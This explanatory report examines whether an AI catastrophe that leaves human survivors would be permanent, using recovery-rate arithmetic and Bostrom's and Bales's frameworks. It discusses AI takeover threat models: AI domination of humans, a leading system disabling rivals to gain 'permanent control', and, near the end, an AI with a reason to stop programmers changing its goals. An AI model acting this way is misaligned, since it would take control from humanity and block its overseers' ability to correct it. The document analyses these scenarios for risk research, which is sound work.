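# Extinction, disempowerment and whether an AI catastrophe would be permanent

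## Why is extinction permanent by itself, when disempowerment is not?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When people apply it to artificial intelligence, they mostly have two outcomes in mind. In one, AI systems cause the death of every human. In the other, humans survive, but AI systems run the world and humans no longer have a meaningful say in its future.

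Writers often group extinction and disempowerment together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports surveys that asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent gave one probability covering both outcomes, and had to decide for themselves what would make disempowerment as permanent as extinction.

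Extinction is permanent because nobody is left to reverse it. Disempowerment leaves survivors who might regain their influence, so anyone who claims it would be permanent has to explain why the survivors and their descendants, even a thousand generations later, would never do so.

### Takeover, extinction, disempowerment, recovery

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over civilization against human wishes, but humans do not necessarily go extinct. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Holden Karnofsky, who explains that by AI "defeating" humanity he means that people could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

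Extinction means the death of all human beings. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People are scattered across the globe, depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and can stay alive without most of what modern civilization provides. So an AI system that wrecked the world economy would need some further mechanism to reach the survivors. Even a population that could no longer reproduce would not be extinct until its last member died.

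Disempowerment means that humans survive but no longer have meaningful influence over the course of civilization. AI takeover is one way this could happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which no AI system seizes power. As AI gradually replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, the means by which people steer those systems, such as voting and consumer choice, weaken. Each decision to hand something over to AI may be sensible at the time. The human population at the end of this process could be large, healthy and rich.

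Recovery means that surviving humans regain meaningful influence over the course of civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki describe meaningful agency as the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI systems operate. Recovery doesn't require people to bring back the old governments and companies or supervise every machine, so humans could recover even in a civilization where AI does nearly all the work.

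After extinction, nobody is left to reverse the catastrophe. An AI system with genetic records might make new humans some day, but humanity would not be doing this for itself, and an argument about AI risk can hardly rely on it. Descendants or successors of another kind might also carry on parts of the human project, so Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction as existential only on the assumption that it would end humanity's relevant prospects. Such successors would affect how much extinction destroys, but they would not bring back the people who died.

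In arguing that extinction would be a permanent catastrophe, the hard part is therefore explaining why nobody at all would survive. For disempowerment, a large part of the difficulty is explaining why people would not regain power afterwards, possibly over a very long time.

### Three kinds of disempowerment, and what recovery from each would be

"Losing power" can mean several things, and people could recover from one without recovering from the others. Bales (2024) distinguishes three of these meanings in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford.

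**Domination** is illegitimate power over people. Roughly, one party has power over another if it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. Power over others need not disempower them. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Domination can exist even when the power is not used, as with a master who never gives orders, but Bales concentrates on cases in which AI systems do use it.

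To recover from domination, humans would need either to remove the AI systems' power over them or to make that power legitimate, for instance by making it answerable to human interests. The second option would leave capable AI systems in place. If the systems merely paused giving orders, active domination would end, but humans would still be dominated because the systems would hold unused power over them.

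**Incapacitation** is the loss of the power to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things that seem worth doing. To recover, people would need resources, safety and freedom to act. They could have all of these under AI rule, just as the subjects of a mild monarchy may live well without a voice in government. An end to incapacitation is therefore weak evidence that humans have regained control of anything beyond their own lives.

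**Disenfranchisement** is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Of Bales's three kinds, it matches disempowerment as defined above, and most writing about takeover is concerned with it. Under Bales's definition, humanity is disenfranchised only if humans play no central role in any process that makes these decisions, even one driven by the whims of a human dictator. So if one person took control from the AI systems and ruled everybody else, humanity would no longer be disenfranchised in this sense, though nearly every human being would still be powerless. Recovery in the minimal sense means that humans regain some influence over civilization's course, whether or not the result is fair or free.

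Humans could lose their influence without being dominated or incapacitated. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone out of slight concern for people, or because humans had weapons destructive enough to deter an attack. Humans would still have lost their say in almost everything that happens. To recover, they would have to gain influence over a galaxy from one planet, which is much harder than getting back a farm or a vote. Bales leaves it partly open whether this case counts as disempowerment.

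Bales also gives a reason why domination, one kind of disempowerment, might end without humans defeating the AI. An AI system has a motive to control people only while they are useful or threatening to it, and it can control them only if it is strong enough. He calls the range of ability where both conditions hold the Goldilocks zone. A system that grew more capable might pass through this zone, dominating humans for a while until it no longer benefited from their labour or was threatened by their anger. It might then leave them alone, particularly if its goals were narrow. Whether disenfranchisement also ended would depend on what else the system was doing with the world, and it might well continue if the system had vast goals.

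So whether humans would recover depends on what they would be recovering. From here on, this report uses "recover" in the strict sense of regaining influence over the course of civilization.

### Permanent, very long and hard to reverse

A permanent state never ends, while a very long one eventually does. A state is hard to reverse if people can end it only with great losses or luck. An AI regime that fell after 50,000 years would have lasted a very long time without being permanent. If people overthrew a regime within a decade but lost half the world's industry in doing so, it would have been hard to reverse even though it was short.

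Policy documents on "loss of control", the usual official term for AI systems operating beyond human direction, do not always distinguish outcomes that are hard to reverse from those that are permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats the two halves of this definition as different kinds of emergency. A note to that definition adds that impossible cases would not always lead to extinction. They could range from dystopias to the complete marginalization of humanity, and would be "locked-in indefinitely". A locked-in state of the world is usually one that, once reached, stays fixed for a very long time or for ever. "Indefinitely" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean without end or merely with no end in sight.

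*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a weaker condition, that there be "no clear path to regaining control". This describes what people can see at the time. Prisoners with no clear path out have sometimes got out because a guard changed sides or a war ended. Seeing no path is a good reason for alarm, but it is far from proof that none will ever open.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats permanence as a separate dimension from severity. It reviews existing definitions of loss of control and finds that they differ on, among other things, whether humans could regain control. It then classifies events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. "Bounded"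 loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

Their example of the strict kind is human extinction. They leave human disempowerment out of scope because its nature is uncertain. This is understandable in a document meant for practical planning, but it means that the category for permanent outcomes holds the one outcome whose permanence needs no argument. They don't assess the difficult candidate, a severe loss of control that people live through and never reverse.

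Sienicki and Sienicki set a stricter standard for claiming that disempowerment is permanent. They separate people's current state from their prospects, since two populations could have equally little influence today and quite different chances of regaining it. They also warn that humans' failure to recover by some date does not show that the loss is permanent. To call it irreversible, one needs to explain why realistic routes to restoration would stay closed, and a low estimated chance of recovery is not enough.

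A low probability of recovery is not enough to make disempowerment permanent for all practical purposes, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### One state with no exit, and one with two

Suppose that in each century humanity is in one of three states: disempowered, recovered or extinct. Extinction is permanent, but disempowered humans can recover, with probability r per century (the recovery rate), or die out, with probability e per century (the extinction rate). Otherwise they remain disempowered. The model stops once humans recover or die out, so it ignores the possibility that humans who regained control might lose it again.

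The numbers that follow are only illustrations. Nobody has observed a population ruled by AI systems, so there is no data for estimating either rate.

Take first a world in which the survivors never die out, so that e is zero, and in which r stays the same. After one century the chance that they are still disempowered is 1 − r. To be disempowered after two centuries they must fail twice, and after n centuries they must have failed n times in a row, which has the probability

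(1 − r)^n.

If the chance of recovery, r, stays at 1% per century, the chance of still being disempowered is about 90% after 10 centuries, one half after 69 (6,900 years, longer than recorded history), 37% after 100, and 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Over unlimited time it falls to zero, so recovery is certain to happen eventually, even though it is unlikely in any given century.

A lower rate does not change this. With r at one in ten thousand per century, the halfway point moves from 69 centuries to about 6,900, but the chance that disempowerment continues still goes to zero. If the rate is constant and recovery is very unlikely in any given century, disempowerment would be very long, but it would be permanent only if the rate were exactly zero.

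After 69 centuries, half of these worlds have still not recovered. An observer in one of them could look back on nearly seven thousand years of failure and wrongly conclude that the situation was hopeless.

### When the recovery rate falls

Things change if recovery gets harder as time goes on. Suppose that the rate starts at 10%, ten times as high as before, and halves each century: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The chance of never recovering is the product

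0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

and this product does not go to zero. It settles at about 0.81. Four in five of these worlds never recover, although their prospects in the first century were much better than those in the previous example.

The reason is that the rates, 10% plus 5% plus 2.5% and so on, add up to no more than 20%, however many centuries one includes. The overall chance of recovery cannot exceed that sum, and is about 19%. Nearly nine-tenths of that chance falls in the first three centuries, so people who have not recovered by then probably never will.

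Disempowerment can be permanent only if the recovery rate falls towards zero fast enough. Suppose the rate in each century is 10% divided by the century's number, so it is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth. This rate shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the sum of the rates grows without limit, which makes recovery certain eventually. Recovery may still take a very long time. The chance of still being disempowered is about 47% after 1,000 centuries and just under 25% after a million centuries.

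The general rule is that, as long as recovery is not guaranteed in some particular century, humans have a chance of never recovering exactly when the rates of all future centuries add up to a finite total. Economists use the same mathematics for the other exit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets the clock to zero at the moment of AI takeover and gives humanity an extinction hazard m(t), a risk of dying out at each instant t. The probability of surviving until time t is then

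M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds),

and its long-run limit can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. If the hazard adds up to infinity, extinction is certain eventually, and the remaining question is how long humanity can expect to last. If the hazard fades fast enough for the total to stay finite, there is a chance that humanity survives for good. Put recovery in the place of extinction and the same formula gives the chance that disempowerment lasts for good.

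| Assumed rates per century | Still disempowered after 69 centuries | Still disempowered after 1,000 centuries | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery 1%, constant; no extinction | 50% | about 1 in 23,000 | all recover |
| Recovery 10%, halving each century; no extinction | 81% | 81% | 81% never recover |
| Recovery 10% divided by the number of the century; no extinction | 61% | 47% | all recover |
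| Recovery 1%, extinction 3%, both constant | 6% | practically none | 75% extinct, 25% recovered |

All the worlds in the first and third rows eventually recover, but after 100,000 years nearly half of those in the third row still haven't, compared with almost none in the first. That difference matters to anyone who cares how long people live without influence, but it doesn't affect whether the loss is permanent.

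A small chance of recovery builds up over time only if it recurs. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that recovery is impossible and an 80% chance that it has a steady probability of 1% per century. The chance of recovery in the first century is then 0.8%. Treating this figure as a constant rate in the formula would make eventual recovery certain, but there is still a 20% chance that humans never recover, because recovery may have been impossible from the start. A writer who says that recovery would have "a tiny chance" could mean a chance that recurs every century or doubt about whether recovery is possible at all. A sceptic who appeals to the length of the future has to claim that the chance recurs, and must also argue for this.

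### When extinction comes first

So far nobody in the model has died out. Now let the recovery rate be 1% and the extinction rate 3%, both constant. In each century 1% of the remaining worlds recover, 3% end in extinction and 96% carry on. Half of them have left the state of disempowerment within about 17 centuries, and in the long run none remain in it. Since extinction is three times as likely as recovery in every century, three quarters of these worlds end in extinction and one quarter recover. In symbols, the share that goes extinct is

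e / (r + e).

This result depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both rates were a hundred times smaller, the split would be the same, but the process would take about a hundred times longer.

In three quarters of these worlds, humans lose their influence and never get it back because they go extinct first. No world in the example has living people who stay disempowered forever. Someone who argues this way therefore only needs to show that humans would probably die out under AI rule before they recovered, not that AI systems could keep them disempowered forever.

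In Bales's account, disenfranchisement removes a safeguard, because many important decisions are now made by people who want humanity to continue. AI systems with no such concern might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of some project, or might decline to prevent a disaster that human governments would have tried to prevent. This is a reason to think that e would be higher under AI rule than it is now. But it does not establish how high e would be or how it would compare with r, and everything depends on their ratio. In some of Bales's own scenarios e might be quite low, such as the one in which AI systems take the galaxy and leave the Earth to people.

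Humanity could live forever under AI control only if the recovery and extinction rates both fell fast enough. Suppose the recovery rate starts at 10% and halves each century, as in the earlier example, while the extinction rate stays at 0.1% per century. Then slightly more than 81% of worlds never recover, and all of those eventually end in extinction, though typically after many hundreds of centuries.

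Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent therefore has to show either that the recovery rate falls towards zero fast enough (or is zero from the first day), or that extinction comes first. Evidence that AI systems would be far stronger than people, that the first uprising would fail, or that control would last for many thousands of years only supports a low recovery rate at the start. That isn't enough, because in the constant example the rate never rose above 1% and every world eventually recovered, while in the halving example it began at 10% and most worlds never did. Permanence depends on whether whatever keeps humans from power goes on getting more secure or leaves them some small chance of recovery every century.

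## What did Bostrom's definition of existential risk require when people survive?

The best-known argument that extinction is a special kind of disaster contrasts it with a disaster that some people survive. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so the death of the last 1% would prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

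Parfit's comparison works only if the survivors of the first war rebuild, though he never says that they do. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) takes up the example and supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which makes about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. If a war kills 99% of the billion and the ten million survivors get back to a billion within 10,000 years, at most about a hundred-thousandth of those lives are lost, while extinction would eliminate all of them. But if the survivors never number more than ten million, only 10^14 lives follow, or 1% of the total. Most people's answer would then be right, because the first war would have destroyed 99% of the possible future lives.

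These figures measure the number of lives but not their quality. Parfit expects that classical utilitarians, who care about the sum of happiness, would agree with him, and so would people who care most about science, art and moral progress. The second group has even more reason to ask whether the survivors rebuild, because a small population living at subsistence level would add little to any of the three.

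The same assumption appears explicitly in later research. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about human extinction. Respondents thought humanity needs to prevent it, but they generally did not find it uniquely bad compared with near-extinction catastrophes "which allow for recovery". That last clause matters to the comparison, because a catastrophe that leaves survivors with no prospect of recovery may be nearly as bad as extinction.

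### Endurable and terminal risks

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) grades risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). After an endurable disaster, people can recover or find ways of coping. A terminal one kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they want. Terminal harm therefore includes loss of freedom as well as death, and his examples include a life sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a people.

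Bostrom described existential risks as both global and terminal. He defined them as risks where a bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom classes "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable for humanity as a whole, because humanity could eventually recover. He still calls it extremely horrible, and allows that it could be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups. He also classes a worldwide dark age as endurable, provided that it passes.

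The Reich in the example ends by assumption. Nobody can assume that about a real regime, so we would have to ask whether humanity could eventually recover from it. "Eventually" has no time limit. Taken literally, a Reich that fell after 50,000 years would be endurable too, and in 2013 Bostrom called even a delay of several million years "brief" on the scale he had in mind. Likewise, anyone who calls rule by AI systems existential on these terms, and not just horrible, has to explain why it would not end.

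In Bales's example, people flourish on Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. These people are "coping" very well, so their loss looks endurable. But the definition is about the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, so whether the loss is existential depends on what the AI systems do with the galaxy. Bostrom does not discuss a case like this.

Bostrom sorts existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", Earth-originating intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with technologically enhanced minds and bodies. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization moves gradually but irrevocably towards a state in which almost nothing we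 value remains. He lists a badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks.

In crunches, shrieks and whimpers someone is still around, so the permanence has to come from somewhere else. How much Bostrom says about it varies:

- For crunches he offers several possible causes. A civilization that collapsed might be unable to climb back because its predecessors had used up the easily reached coal, oil and ores, although surviving records would make the climb easier. A world government might stop progress for good if surveillance or mind control protected it from insurrection. He also observes that progress has stood still or gone backwards in many places for significant periods, which is evidence that stagnation can last a long time but not that it can last for ever.
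- For whimpers he describes a mechanism. Among minds that can copy themselves quickly, those that spend resources on things we value may lose out to those that spend everything on growth. Once such a contest has begun, it may be impossible to halt.
- For the shriek in which an intolerant world government takes over, he simply supposes that the government "is stable".

One of Bostrom's footnotes comes very close to describing disempowerment by AI. It concerns a badly programmed superintelligence that decides to hold humanity back indefinitely. Bostrom discusses how to classify this outcome, but not what would keep the machine in charge. He writes "whimper", although the note is attached to the list of crunches and the reasoning fits a crunch better. He says the outcome would be a shriek if the machine were advanced enough to count as a form of posthumanity itself.

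### Why would a collapsed civilization not recover?

By 2013 Bostrom had rebuilt the classes around "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. His new definition covers any risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will die out too early, or that its prospects of developing well will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a survey of possible definitions, the Oxford philosopher Greaves notes that this wording requires permanence, which some of the alternatives do not.

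| Class in 2013 | What happens | What stands in the way of recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Nobody is left, though another intelligent species might evolve |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Bostrom asks for an explanation and suggests some |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | "Irremediably" is part of the definition; he suggests mechanisms for some cases |
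| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later events ruin | "Permanent" is part of the definition; he thinks the outcome may be very unlikely |

Bostrom sets his strictest requirement for permanent stagnation. He says one might expect people to rebuild civilization eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps following a global nuclear war. Anyone who proposes a permanent collapse therefore needs "an account of why recovery would not occur".

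In a note, Bostrom gives three possible reasons why survivors might never recover. The catastrophe might permanently destroy a resource that recovery depends on. The human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly. Or somebody might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilization, and nobody could ever eradicate the knowledge. He doesn't defend any of these at length, and each is open to dispute (people sometimes find substitutes for a missing resource, for instance). But they are the right sort of explanation, because each involves an obstacle that time alone would not remove, and heavy losses and a slow start are not enough to meet his definition.

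Bostrom also doubts that a civilization would collapse and recover over and over without ever reaching maturity. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down global civilization each time but too weak to kill everyone. It would also have to return whenever people had rebuilt to a certain level, despite random differences between the cycles and attempts to learn from earlier failures. He adds that if many cycles were normal, it would be odd for us to be in the first one.

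Bostrom argues that the cycle of collapse and recovery is more likely to break over a longer horizon, with humanity either progressing towards maturity or collapsing without recovery and perhaps going extinct. As with a constant recovery rate, even a small chance of a break in each cycle adds up, unless that chance shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next. Bostrom doesn't discuss whether it could shrink this way, but he gives reasons for expecting variation to continue.

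Bostrom concedes in a note that the cycles would not literally go on for ever. They would last a very long time and end in human extinction, without humanity ever reaching maturity. So the stagnation is permanent in this case because extinction comes before recovery.

Another note suggests a possible deadline for recovery, because a stagnant civilization might not survive after the Earth becomes uninhabitable, perhaps a billion years (ten million centuries) from now. If the chance of recovery were constant, it would have to be as low as about 1 in 14 million per century for half of all stagnant civilizations to miss that deadline. The deadline therefore gives someone who thinks recovery has a small but steady chance little reason to call stagnation permanent.

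Bostrom also applies the point about long horizons to "plateauing", in which progress levels off far below maturity. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks technological change, which is the stagnation scenario most like rule by AI. He suggests, in a single sentence, that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. This could explain why humanity would not recover, but it addresses only overthrow. The regime might still end because its rulers change their minds or fall out over the succession.

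### Flawed beyond repair

If AI systems took over and people survived, the result would usually not be stagnation in Bostrom's sense, because he counts a sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines as technologically mature even if it has not yet built everything it could. If such a civilization wastes most of the future's potential, the outcome is flawed realization, provided that the flaw is irremediable, which he defines as not feasibly correctable afterwards.

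The definition of a flawed realization is not enough to establish that a given AI takeover would be one. Anyone who calls AI rule over surviving humans a flawed realization is claiming that the situation could never be remedied, and needs a reason for that claim just as much as someone who predicts a permanent collapse.

Bostrom gives reasons why the loss might be permanent in one of his two subclasses, "ephemeral realization", in which a civilization uses mature technology well at first but is bound to degenerate. It might splinter into factions that can never reunite, because the approach to maturity was the last and best chance to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Competition among machine intelligences might wear away what was valuable, or rival colonizers might burn up cosmic resources in a race for space. The last of these losses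 would clearly be permanent, because burnt resources can't be recovered. He is more doubtful that a war would be permanent, since a treaty or a conquest would probably end it at some point.

He gives no such reasons for "unconsummated realization", in which a civilization has mature technology but never puts it to good use. In his main example, machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, leaving a rich world with arguably nobody to enjoy it. In another, there are vast numbers of minds, all far less happy than they could have been. Those minds have the best possible technology and an enormous amount of time, so it is unclear why they wouldn't improve their lives later. There may be a good reason, such as opposition from whoever controls the technology, but Bostrom doesn't give one. He also doesn't apply the point about long horizons here, although it seems at least as relevant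 to a mature civilization as to a plateau.

Bostrom did not think that every bad future with survivors would be permanent. One of his examples is a small human population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological capabilities unused. He writes that this would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed".

Bostrom comes closest to a general argument for permanence when he explains why a good mature civilization would probably stay good. Its space colonies would protect it from any disaster on a single planet, it would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice would help it foresee threats. A bad mature civilization would have the same advantages and might be just as hard to dislodge. Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion, and only part of it would follow. His reasons concern accidents, new technologies and threats that a civilization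 can foresee and wants to prevent, so they don't show that the rulers of a bad civilization would never change course.

### Successors, including the AI

Even if humanity went extinct, another intelligent species might evolve and take its place during the billion years or so that the Earth may stay habitable. Bostrom considers this very far from certain, and less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes and our other close relatives. The new species might also lack the qualities that we have reason to value, since intelligence does not guarantee them.

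A comment in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Concepts of existential catastrophe* quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill as writing that the chances of humanity re-evolving are minuscule. The commenter objects that a different intelligent species might evolve. The objection has some force for an asteroid strike or a pandemic, which would leave the planet free for a new species. After an AI takeover, AI systems might still control the planet, and a system that had killed people because they were a threat would have the same reason to stop a new intelligent species.

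The AI systems might themselves be humanity's successors. By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, where "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He chose this broad sense because he saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species determine what is valuable. If people changed themselves so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe and might be a great improvement.

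Bostrom's earlier paper, from 2002, was less clear about this. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that the paper defined existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life but also described it as a risk to "humankind as a whole".

An AI system that killed every human and kept running would have come from Earth and could easily be intelligent in the broad sense. If so, "humanity", meaning Earth-originating intelligent life, would not have gone extinct. The case would then move from human extinction, the first class in Bostrom's 2013 paper, to flawed realization, if it was an existential catastrophe at all. Bostrom seems to have missed this in 2002, when he listed a superintelligence that annihilates humankind among the "bangs". A bang requires Earth-originating intelligent life to go extinct,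 but the machine in his example survives and turns the solar system into a giant calculating device.

Other definitions differ on which machines would count as survivors. Greaves considers one that requires the extinction of life that is both sentient and intelligent, so an intelligent machine would count only if it had feelings. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose wording *Are existential risks just about humanity* sets beside Bostrom's, includes any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, so whether a machine counts depends on whether it is a moral agent.

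If AI kills every human, humanity cannot undo that, but it is a further claim that the future stays worthless. Greaves notes that a takeover by non-sentient AI that leaves humans extinct need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. An AI system without that aim at the start might acquire it later. Nobody would be left to push it in that direction, and most changes of goal would presumably be no improvement, so the chance in any century could be far lower than the chance that survivors recover. But if that chance stayed above some fixed level for as long as the system ran, it would add up over the centuries, as the survivors' chance would. Someone who uses the broad sense of "humanity" and calls the killing of every human by AI an existential catastrophe must therefore also argue that the loss is permanent, by showing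 that the system's goals would not change for the better before most of the future's value was gone.

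## How did the superintelligence argument come to treat both outcomes as permanent?

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all fields) both as a cause of extinction and as a ruler. In the extinction entry, people give the machine the wrong goals, and it destroys humankind in pursuing them. He assumes its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do so.

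In the other entry, a badly programmed superintelligence takes over and carries out its faulty goals. The entry is one sentence long and gives no reason why the machine would stay in power. He says a little more about other rulers in the same paper. Besides the world government protected by surveillance or mind control, he describes a human mind that is copied into a computer and enhanced to superintelligence. It might keep its lead by stopping anyone else from being uploaded.

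Over the next twelve years he worked out several reasons why a superintelligent ruler would last, mostly while arguing about who would decide what happens to the resources of the universe.

### A ruler that nobody can threaten

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that the powers of the single decision-making agency at the top of a singleton include effective control over the major features of its domain and the ability to "prevent any threats (internal or external) to its own existence and supremacy". A singleton need not disempower anyone, however. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone follows because doing so benefits them. A superintelligent machine could also be one while doing so little that the people living under it hardly noticed.

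Nobody can overthrow an AI system that is a singleton in this sense, because the definition includes the power to defeat every challenger. This makes permanence look easier to establish than it is, since anyone who relies on the definition first has to show that the system could put down every revolt. The definition also covers only threats. It doesn't rule out a singleton handing power back or changing its aims, so even the rule of a perfect singleton could end in recovery.

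Bostrom addresses permanence separately from the definition. He writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies become good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging.

He also argues that a bad singleton would be harder to get rid of than a bad state. When a single country stagnates or ruins its economy, competitors can overtake it, other states can intervene, and some of its people can leave. Foreign technology eventually arrives, and richer or freer societies nearby give reformers a model. None of this can happen when the regime covers the whole world. This is a good argument that the chance of recovery would be lower under a singleton. But change could still come from inside, through a revolt or a change of policy at the top, and the argument doesn't show whether those routes would close over time.

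Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) objects to the definition of a singleton. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that eliminates every possible agency, no matter what the agency does. The most likely example is the end of the universe. If the universe runs down to maximum entropy, nothing can process information any more, and it is hard to see how an agency could operate without doing so. Other candidates are a collapse of the universe, the exhaustion of some essential resource, and a spontaneous change in the vacuum that spreads at the speed of light. If any of these is coming, no agency can prevent every threat to itself, so strictly speaking there can be no singletons.

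The objection is right about the wording, but it gives little reason to think disempowered humans could recover. The same events would kill those humans too, causing extinction rather than recovery. The objection would be relevant to recovery only if there were a threat that the AI could not avoid but people could survive.

### From a lead of a few months to control of the world

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, uses a thinner definition, in which the defining feature of a singleton is only that it can solve all major global coordination problems. The power to prevent every threat has gone from the definition, so the durability of an AI singleton has to come from the argument. (The older wording has lived on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, published in 2025, still quotes it.)

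The argument begins with a race between projects. Bostrom asks whether one of them could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. His answer depends mostly on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the transition from human-level AI to a system far beyond it. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anybody else starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. For six strategically important technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and human spaceflight, he estimates that the nearest follower was between one and 60 months behind the leader.

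A short lead could be enough even when the takeoff takes a year. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival follows six months behind. When the leader finishes in month 12, the rival is six months into its own takeoff and three months short of the crossover point. The leader could then disable the rival and, in Bostrom's words, turn its lead into "permanent control".

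The word "permanent" has little support here. The example shows why the leader would win, but a winner can lose power later. The reasons for thinking this winner would keep power are in other parts of the book.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed the example's starting point in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because an inventor gains more by selling or leasing them than by keeping them, and that even in wartime, coalitions share technology until at most a handful of factions are left. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Grace added that AI systems could be more capable than all of humanity together without any of them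 holding a decisive advantage, since different people might control different copies.

If Christiano is right, AI systems might still take over, but several would share power, so one argument for permanence, that the AI would have no rivals, would not apply. The surviving humans might find allies among the competing systems, but they might also get caught in a war between them.

A project with a decisive advantage must also choose to use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not take over the world. Bostrom lists what holds human organizations back: dislike of large gambles, moral limits on what they will do, uncertainty about how a seizure of power would turn out, and the sacrifices it would require. An AI might lack the first two restraints and be held back less by the others.

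Of the restraints on his list, the difficulty of internal coordination matters most for permanence. Imagine a hundred people of whom sixty could seize power and shut out the other forty. Nothing would then stop thirty-five of the sixty from shutting out the remaining twenty-five, and then twenty of the thirty-five from doing it again. Each of the sixty therefore has a reason not to begin, since they might be shut out later. An AI that is a single unified agent would not have this problem, either while taking power or afterwards. It would have no ambitious generals or disgruntled officials, and its parts need not have interests of their own, so it would not face much of what has ended human regimes.

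Bostrom also deals briefly with ageing. He thinks a superintelligence that could manufacture things at the molecular level, and had no intelligent opposition, could overcome any natural obstacle to surviving indefinitely. People have often got rid of a dictatorship when the dictator was dying or when rivals were fighting over the succession, and neither opportunity would arise under such a superintelligence.

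### What the AI wants, and why it would go on wanting it

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence could care only about calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom thinks such a goal is more likely than a humane one unless developers make a special effort, because it is much easier to write a program that counts digits than one that measures human flourishing.

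Nick Bostrom's "instrumental convergence thesis" is that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both benefit from surviving, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources.

They would also benefit from keeping their goals. If a pi-calculating system's goal changed, it would stop calculating pi, which would be a bad result by its current goal. So it has a reason to prevent any change to that goal, whether by human programmers or by itself.

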